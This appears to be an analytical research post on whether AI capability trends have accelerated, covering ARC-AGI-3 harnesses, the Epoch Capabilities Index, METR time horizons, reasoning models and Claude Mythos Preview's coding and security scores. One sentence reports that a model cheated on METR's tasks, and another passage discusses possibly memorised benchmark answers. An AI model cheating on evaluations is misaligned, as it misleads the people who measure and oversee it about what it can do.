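A one-unit rise in log-odds also doesn't represent a fixed gain in ability, because the gain needed depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. A modest improvement can take a model from failing nearly all the tasks to passing nearly all of them if they are about equally hard, but it raises the score only a little if they range from trivial to almost impossible. ARC-AGI-3 excluded games that random play could solve, and its games were designed for people to finish in about 20 minutes. This probably left a fairly narrow range of difficulty, so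 a rapid rise in scores was likely once models could play at all.

The two revised versions of SWE-bench show how much the measured rate of progress depends on the choice of tasks. Both consist of repairs and additions to existing software, but the log-odds of the best score rose by 0.35 in six months on Verified and by 2.6 in eight months on Pro, which is more than five times as fast per month. Progress in programming would have seemed almost stopped on Verified alone and very fast on Pro alone.

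### One model, two harnesses

On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same private games. It used the Provider Adapter harness for this test, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it.

ARC Prize originally decided against custom harnesses for official scores. In an early trial, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such a harness mostly measures the ingenuity of the people who built it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows how much this can matter, with entries on the public games in May 2026 ranging from 5.2%, for a general-purpose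 harness with memory and tools, to 63.1%.

OpenAI objected in July that the official harness was holding models back. After every move it discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises the earlier conversation. With these changes and no new model, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The gain is 1.4 in log-odds, about the same as the step from Opus 5 to Astra on the Standard harness.

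OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its objection was reasonable because the two settings are standard in its own products and have nothing to do with puzzle games. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The Standard harness is better for tracking progress because only the model changes between tests. The Provider Adapter better shows what customers can already do with the model.

Mixing scores from the two harnesses makes the rise look much larger than it was. After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison, but later pointed out that the fair one is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

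The harness doesn't explain the whole gap between Sol and Astra, which is clearly the better player. With similar memory settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the private ones at every reasoning setting, including none. But TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which the older Opus 5 cleared every level. It gives no details of the set-up, so the result might again be due to human ingenuity. If it isn't, the underlying ability existed before Astra, and people saw a jump only because a better harness arrived later.

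### Whether Astra's score was a break in the trend

AI Impacts' method can't convert Astra's result into years, because ARC-AGI-3 had existed for only about six months and its first scores were close to zero. Most new benchmarks have the same problem because their developers choose tasks that current models fail. Scores therefore start out low and flat, then rise steeply if models improve at all.

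Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. This makes the score closer to an all-or-nothing measure for each level, and such measures can rise abruptly while the underlying skill improves gradually.

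Keeping the tasks secret doesn't fully protect the benchmark either, because a developer can generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier tests in the series. Those tests use numbers to stand for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 matched each number to the right colour without being told the code. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. If OpenAI did, the 62.7% would be a less reliable sign of how well Astra learns something new.

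Results on other tests can help distinguish a general advance from a narrow one. Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, but the two tied at 67 on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as TNW reports. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70. The order was different on another coding test, FrontierSWE v2, for which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Astra 65.5%, Fable 5.1 56.3% and its successor, Fable 5.2, 69.9%. So Astra was ahead of the earlier Anthropic models in unfamiliar games but not consistently in programming, whereas a sudden gain in general ability should have shown up in both.

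## Reasoning models and the faster trend since 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, almost three years after Shulman named his sign. Reasoning models soon set records in programming and mathematics, the two fields he had picked. They are the obvious candidate for the discovery he described, which had to be local, not come from larger inputs, and matter much more than the Transformer.

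Researchers already knew that a language model does better on hard questions when it writes out intermediate steps. Reasoning training builds on this with reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program with tests. The model makes many attempts, each with long written working, and the training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. A developer can then use more compute both for this extra training and for longer working each time somebody asks a question.

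Judging whether the new method broke a trend requires a measure that covers the years before and after it. Most benchmarks are useful for too short a time, but two measures were built to last longer.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. They assume that

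score = σ(α(C − D)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. In an invented example, a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a model a capability of 145. The model scores 73% if α is 0.2, but 92% if the tasks are more alike and α is 0.5. In log-odds, the formula is a straight line.

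Benchmarks can be put on the same scale because some models took more than one. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test link all three. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction, so they fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero. Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

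Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and fits two connected straight lines to the 17 that set a record on release. The best fit puts the break between the lines at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration, though the two slopes give 85%, and its 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. In resampled data, two lines did better than a single line 80 to 90% of the time, depending on the penalty for the extra parameters. Epoch AI didn't test the two lines against smooth exponential growth.

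These are some of the records:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, which scored 135.2. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to o1, the record rose by 10.0 points in a little under seven months. At the old rate, that rise would have taken about 14 months, so by AI Impacts' formula the first reasoning models put the index between seven and eight months ahead. This is a real but small departure from the earlier trend. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, had improved on GPT-4o by 4.0 points in eleven days, about as much as o1-mini then improved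 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The scores are also uncertain by several points either way.

The table shows that the record rose by only 1.5 points in the thirteen months after GPT-4, a flat period that is not visible in the fitted slopes. The fitted break falls right at the end of this period, so some of the faster progress afterwards may have been catching up.

### METR's time horizon

METR works out a model's time horizon from its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In the notation of Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, it fits this curve to each model's results:

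p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time *t*, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the chance is 50%. If β is 1 (with natural logarithms) and the horizon is one hour, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted by release date, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time.

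METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for an older set of 170 tasks and a revised set of 228:

| Models released since | Older tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR reused the old values for models from before 2023. In the later rows, the new tasks alone made progress look faster, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR concludes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

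In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress on the fastest trend in the table, so the correction has little bearing on whether progress sped up.

Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that the time horizon for software tasks will reach one month at the end of 2027 if it doubles every four months, and at the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven. The month is how long the task would take a person with little prior knowledge of the project.

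A statistical re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), suggests that part of the acceleration is a property of the tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

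The leading models crossed that easy stretch just when the trend seemed to speed up. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 to 90 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every 113 days. Two pairs of models are thin evidence, but they suggest that the easy stretch explains only part of the speed-up, because 113 days is still far shorter than 196 days.

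### A break that comes too early

Epoch AI's date appears too early for reasoning models to explain the faster trend. The trend bends in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the 90% interval ends on 19 August, also before the release. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on METR's data, first put the break in February or March 2024. Later repeated fits with some of the models left out gave a median in late April and a 95th percentile in May. However, Epoch AI's fit to METR's data gives October 2024, a month after o1-preview.

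The fitting method can explain an early date. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so the fit can't include a jump. Suppose reasoning models brought a sudden gain of 3 points in September 2024 and a faster trend from then on. The new line is steeper than the old one by about 7 points a year, so if it is extended backwards, it crosses the old line about five months before the jump. The fit would therefore show a gentle bend in April, although nothing happened then. The assumed gain of 3 points is smaller than o1-mini's lead over the previous record.

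Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has since tested an explanation that allows for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and checked how well each predicted the later results. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on any single measure, so the growth rate remains uncertain. But the early break is no longer a good reason to rule out reasoning models as the cause of the faster trend.

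### What else could have caused it

Reasoning training arrived alongside other changes, and Epoch AI points out that its label covers several of them. Within a few months, developers also began using more reinforcement learning in general and more compute for each answer.

Training compute was already growing before 2024, and the old slope reflects that growth. For compute to explain the faster trend, its growth must have sped up somewhere. This plausibly happened in reinforcement learning, because it started as a small share of the total. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold before it reaches half of the current total. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts on these grounds that the pace will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027.

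Training aimed at code is another possible cause, and it best fits an early break in the trend. Readers of the post on METR's trend pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and was unusually good at software. It kept up with o1 on software tasks without writing out long reasoning, so people suspected that Anthropic had used reinforcement learning on code before OpenAI released o1-preview. Others mentioned cleaner data and a larger share of software in the training material. These are guesses from outside, since laboratories don't publish the details. Outsiders can see, however, that developers specialise. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Anthropic's models on versions of the ECI built only from software or only from mathematics benchmarks. The models have scored above their general level in software through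 most generations, and below it in mathematics.

The fourth measure in Epoch AI's test, WeirdML, also supports this explanation. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, with no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the results best, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on this kind of work. But it warns that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably.

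The last possibility is that the speed-up comes from the tests. The ECI and the time horizon both accelerated in 2024, which is some evidence against this, but *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that they may share a flaw, because people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. Both measures also rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. So an average over these tests will rise faster than an average over all useful work. The gains are still real, but they are limited to the kind of work that was tested, which includes the two fields Shulman named.

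Reasoning training, defined broadly to include reinforcement learning on code, is the best-supported cause of the faster trend since 2024. Its timing fits if the trend is allowed to include a jump, and it explains why progress sped up in programming and mathematics but apparently not on WeirdML.

### A forecast of a plateau

Ge and colleagues accept that reasoning caused the recent gains and draw the opposite conclusion about the future. New technologies often improve slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all, which gives an S-shaped curve. In their model, a reasoning model's time horizon is

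h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning),

where *base* and *reasoning* each follow an S-curve over time and the γs are constants. For other models the reasoning term is zero. Because the two parts multiply, one can take over as the other flattens, and the product looks exponential for years. They prove a general version, in which a product of many staggered S-curves keeps growing until the last one has passed its midpoint. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is betting that another breakthrough as good as reasoning will arrive in time.

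In the model fitted to 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025, base ability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. A single S-curve fitted to the horizons had already passed its midpoint, on 6 June 2025.

The single S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues computed the errors in minutes, while METR fits logarithms. In minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon is far larger than a tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds, so the comparison depends largely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted, and that their model has more parameters. They say that both their forecast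 and continued exponential growth are plausible.

Claude Opus 4.5's result counts against the single S-curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint. Near the midpoint of this one, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes (April 2025) and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes (July 2025), so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't included in the fit, came out in the same month as the latest model that was, and reached 289 minutes on the same tasks. The interval around that estimate runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it doesn't rule out a ceiling of 200.

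The two-part model is harder to refute. At its midpoint, reasoning is at half its final value, which leaves room for about one more doubling of the horizon, plus any further gains from base ability. Extending METR's long-run trend from GPT-5's 138 minutes in August 2025 gives about seven hours in July 2026, so the plateau should be near 15 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was at least 16 hours, which is around the predicted plateau before the levelling-off was due to begin. This is evidence against the forecast but doesn't rule it out, because measurements of horizons this long are so imprecise.

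### How a jump could hide

METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. Its revised set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them. By May 2026, it considered time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

Wide uncertainty in time-horizon estimates makes jumps hard to detect. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the revised tasks, 170 to 729 minutes, covers 2.1 doublings, or more than eight months of progress at four months per doubling. An interval of 8.5 to 55 hours covers 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months. The first reasoning models put the ECI seven or eight months ahead of its old trend. A jump of that size between two models with such wide intervals could easily go unnoticed, and an ordinary improvement could be mistaken for a jump.

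The scoring rules add further doubt. METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is longer if runs in which the model cheated count as successes rather than failures.

Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results without treating those times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. This bias has not been tested.

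*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that rival growth curves fit the data about equally well, so even perfect timing wouldn't settle the shape of the curve. It also argues that METR overstates the horizon at 80% success roughly tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate. Correcting this lowers the whole line without changing its slope, so it delays forecasts by no more than about a year.

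### Readings from late 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, so the plateau that Ge and colleagues forecast for the second half of the year has not appeared so far. The models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

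Two weeks earlier, METR had reported on Anthropic after eleven weeks with access to some of the company's internal data. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period, which began in March 2024, largely coincides with the fast stretch in Epoch AI's index, so if the figure is right, the trend has accelerated a second time.

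That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other laboratories (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR itself cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The estimate also relies on unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Outsiders can't check which reading is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

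In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the charts mislead. He uses OpenAI's data on research tasks its own staff gave to AI. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected, since they need a clear pass or fail and real work is messier. Four months of data from one company can't overturn a trend of several years, and he had little comparable data from Anthropic. But his result agrees with METR's result on judgement, and both suggest that the fast trend applies mainly to work that can be checked.

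### Whether the sign of 2021 appeared

A graph of loss on existing code might not have shown the progress made by reasoning models, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of accurate prediction of text. Whether models solve the problems is a fairer test of Shulman's sign.

DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) that its reasoning model scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition, where the best human contestant scored 90. This is the company's own claim, the model used a great deal of compute, and the exam was almost a year old. A single score also can't show how suddenly the ability arrived. Epoch AI's mathematics index is better evidence of that, and it shows a jump and a steeper trend for reasoning models.

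There was a kink in both of the fields Shulman named. Measuring it in compute, as he and Christiano did, makes it easier to judge whether it was huge. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, and o1, seven months later, has 2.28. Their estimate of how much capability rises with training compute, based on three families of Meta's models, implies that getting from GPT-4o to o1 without better methods would have taken about 20 times as much training compute. The three families differ so much that the answer could be anywhere from 13 to 70 times. Christiano had found reductions in compute of about tenfold and a hundredfold for the Transformer. Reasoning training was apparently a discovery of the same order, while Shulman had asked for one with much more impact.

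It also fails Shulman's other condition, at least in part. The factor of 20 includes everything else that OpenAI improved in those months and ignores the extra compute that o1 uses for every answer. Some of the gain came from larger inputs, which Shulman had excluded. The discovery also spread beyond OpenAI within months. DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-preview's ECI score in January 2025, four months after o1-preview's release, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 in February.

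By Shulman's own terms, then, the sign did not appear. Christiano's forecast did worse than that result suggests. He had said he would be very surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on compute. For the innovation's share of the factor of 20 to be as low as four, longer working and other improvements would have to account for a factor of five. But the rest of his forecast held up well. Many companies were working on the problem, the leader's advantage lasted a few months, and the index ended up less than a year ahead of its old trend when o1 came out.

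## Claude Mythos Preview: a possible jump measured several ways

The first reasoning models improved because of a training method that other companies soon copied. Claude Mythos Preview, the next model that many people called a discontinuity, is harder to judge because Anthropic hasn't published how it achieved the gain. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Outsiders have to rely on measurements, and estimates of how far the model was ahead of trend range from under one month to ten months.

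### Anthropic's test of its own trend

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic looked for a break in the trend using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It calibrated this index on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Only a few tests and models link the internal scores to the public ones, so Anthropic warned against comparing its index with Epoch AI's.

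It then took the Claude models that had set a company record, fitted one straight line to the earlier ones and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier. It did this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, the later slope was 67.4 points a year.

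The range is so wide partly because a slope ratio depends on both the size of a gain and the time since the last release. Suppose the old trend is 13.6 points a year and a new model lands 5.8 points above it. The line from the previous model to the new one is 1.9 times as steep as the old trend if the releases are six months apart, but 3.6 times as steep if they are two months apart, even though the new model is equally far above the trend in both cases. The ratio also can't distinguish a one-time jump from a change of slope.

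The distance above the old line is easier to interpret. Anthropic gave that figure nine days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 for general use. It conceded that this model was weaker than Mythos Preview, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). A line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months of progress. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than a month of progress, which is within the error bars.

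Five months is a loose estimate. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's collection are too easy for Mythos Preview, so they provide little information about how far it exceeds the level they test. Anthropic later published an estimate of 158.9 for the model's best version, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. Even if the old line were known exactly, that interval would put the model anywhere from about three to nine months ahead.

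Anthropic checked the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as of each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at first. Its biggest remaining worry was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable choice could make the departure larger or smaller.

### One company's models or everyone's

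Anthropic's trend includes only its own models. Naam converted the scores to the public ECI scale and compared them with other developers' scores. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Mythos Preview still broke the trend for Claude models on Naam's chart, but only by taking Anthropic from well below OpenAI's models to slightly above them, and progress across the industry had not sped up.

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from about four weeks after the announcement, estimates the model's public ECI score in three ways:

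| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's benchmarks, where Anthropic had published a score | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same with SWE-bench Pro instead of Verified, and a few tests added | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion from Anthropic's index | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

The last row and Naam's chart both start from Anthropic's own scores, so neither is an independent measurement. The last row may also be slightly too high. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had set its scale by giving 130 points to the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI gives 130 to the original. By July, Anthropic's chart was using the original, from June 2024. Naam said he had used a Claude model for his conversion, and one converted score, for Claude 3 Opus, doesn't seem to match the public index.

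Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed that Naam's comparison was meaningful. Zvi mentions this objection without giving Greenblatt's reasoning. He thinks the comparison is meaningful but prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. Those models did worse on the ECI than their general ability would suggest, and Mythos Preview presumably has the same weaknesses. If its ECI score no longer lags its general ability, Zvi argues, one should expect more from later Claude models.

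The two results are compatible. If Mythos Preview was five months ahead of Anthropic's trend and one or two months ahead of the industry's, Anthropic had been three or four months behind the leaders on this measure. The industry's trend is the right baseline for predicting when a given ability will exist anywhere, and Mythos Preview hardly departed from it. Anthropic's own trend is better for judging whether something changed inside the company, and the departure from that trend is hard to dismiss. The choice of tests also matters. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other long tasks, while mathematics does more to separate the top models on Epoch AI's index. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because skill at programming and other long tasks could speed up AI research.

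*How good is Mythos?* also dates models inconsistently, using the announcement date for Mythos Preview and the public release date for every other model. If a model of exactly that level had been released publicly in June, it would have been about three months ahead of Anthropic's trend instead of five.

### Coding scores

Mythos Preview's largest lead was on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 93.9%. *How good is Mythos?* puts that score ten months ahead of trend. Much of the lead reflects slow earlier progress. The best score had risen by only one point a month over the previous half-year, and at that rate a 13-point gain would take more than a year.

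The score is also suspiciously high. To reach it, Mythos Preview must have passed more than 50 of the 82 problems that OpenAI had found seriously flawed. Lucky guesses may explain some of these passes, but memorised answers are a more likely explanation for so many.

On SWE-bench Pro the model scored 77.8%, about three months ahead of trend. This was its best result on any benchmark that *How good is Mythos?* rated high quality, although later audits found that many Pro tasks are broken too. Anthropic had an AI judge estimate the probability that the model had memorised each solution, and concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for its gains on the SWE-bench tests. But the median estimate was higher for Pro (42%) than for Verified (35%), even though Pro's makers had chosen projects whose code was less likely to be in training data. Either Pro has leaked more than people thought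 or the judge is unreliable. The blogger K. Matthew Dupree showed in a simulation that, if the judge is imperfect, Anthropic's check can clear a model whose entire gain comes from memorisation.

On other benchmarks, Mythos Preview's lead was small or absent. It scored 56.8% without web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The previous best was 46.4%, and the result was 1.2 months ahead of trend. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a varied set of command-line tasks, Mythos Preview scored 82% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within weeks of the announcement, scored 82.7%. A version of GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview at finding obscure facts on the web.

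### Security tests

Anthropic had claimed a leap in computer security, and two careful estimates disagree about it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into an index of the same kind as the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

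*How good is Mythos?* fitted a separate trend in log-odds to each of its security tests and took the median across tests. By this method, Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months.

One reason for the gap is that the two analyses partly measured different models. Anthropic had let some testers use an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that went to companies in April was much stronger. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated networks that require a long chain of steps. When *How good is Mythos?* appeared, no model had completed the network called Cooling Tower. The April version later completed it in three out of ten attempts.

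The choice of tests also matters. Much of the lead Epoch AI found comes from two new, harder benchmarks that had come out by the time it published in June. Older tests left little room for higher scores. The two analyses disagree about whether this is true of CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats the test as having plenty of room left and uses the near-tie as its strongest evidence against a jump. Epoch AI considers both scores close to the highest achievable, because some of the tasks are badly specified. If the highest achievable score were 95%, the two models would differ by 0.12 in log-odds. If it were 85%, they would differ by 0.54, more than four times as much.

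Epoch AI's estimate deserves more weight for the version that companies received, because it uses more tests and is based on that version. But its interval is wide, and its trend covers little more than a year.

AISI's other results suggest something between the two. On its shorter challenges, *How good is Mythos?* puts the model roughly two months ahead of trend, though the data would also fit a model exactly on trend. On a simulated network called The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. However, Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt, and GPT-5.5 later completed all 32 in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview's average number of steps was only slightly above the trend.

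A test by Anthropic shows even more clearly how a strict scoring rule enlarges the gap. Models had 250 attempts to exploit since-patched flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. A full success scored 1 and partial control scored 0.5. The figures come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Full success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 35.2% |
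| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 86.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% |

Mythos Preview scored eight times as high as Opus 4.8, a later model, when only full successes counted, and about a quarter higher when partial successes counted too. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Zvi quotes, thought strict scoring had made mostly steady progress look sudden, since scores on one security benchmark had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Zvi replied that the strict measure is sometimes the one that matters, and he is surely right about attacks on software.

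The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at discovering flaws is weaker than the evidence that it was much better at exploiting known ones. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so companies were searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked.

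### What caused the gain

Todd considers four explanations for the departure from Anthropic's trend: chance or catching up, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills in long tasks that will make progress faster from now on, and AI help with Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible.

The best-supported guess is that the extra compute went into making the model larger. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's Opus models, so Todd infers that it was about five times as large. Zvi thinks the model wasn't a break in the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that Anthropic's new ability to make good use of such a size was. The next model, Opus 4.7, had the benefit of Anthropic's latest work but not of the larger size, and it fell on the old trend line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi took this as confirmation.

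Anthropic itself credits human research. The people responsible for the advances told it in interviews that they had made them without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admits that this is its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. The two accounts are compatible if the advance was a way to train a much larger model successfully. Such a case would fit awkwardly with Shulman's 2021 standard, because the gain would come from a discovery that made larger inputs worth buying.

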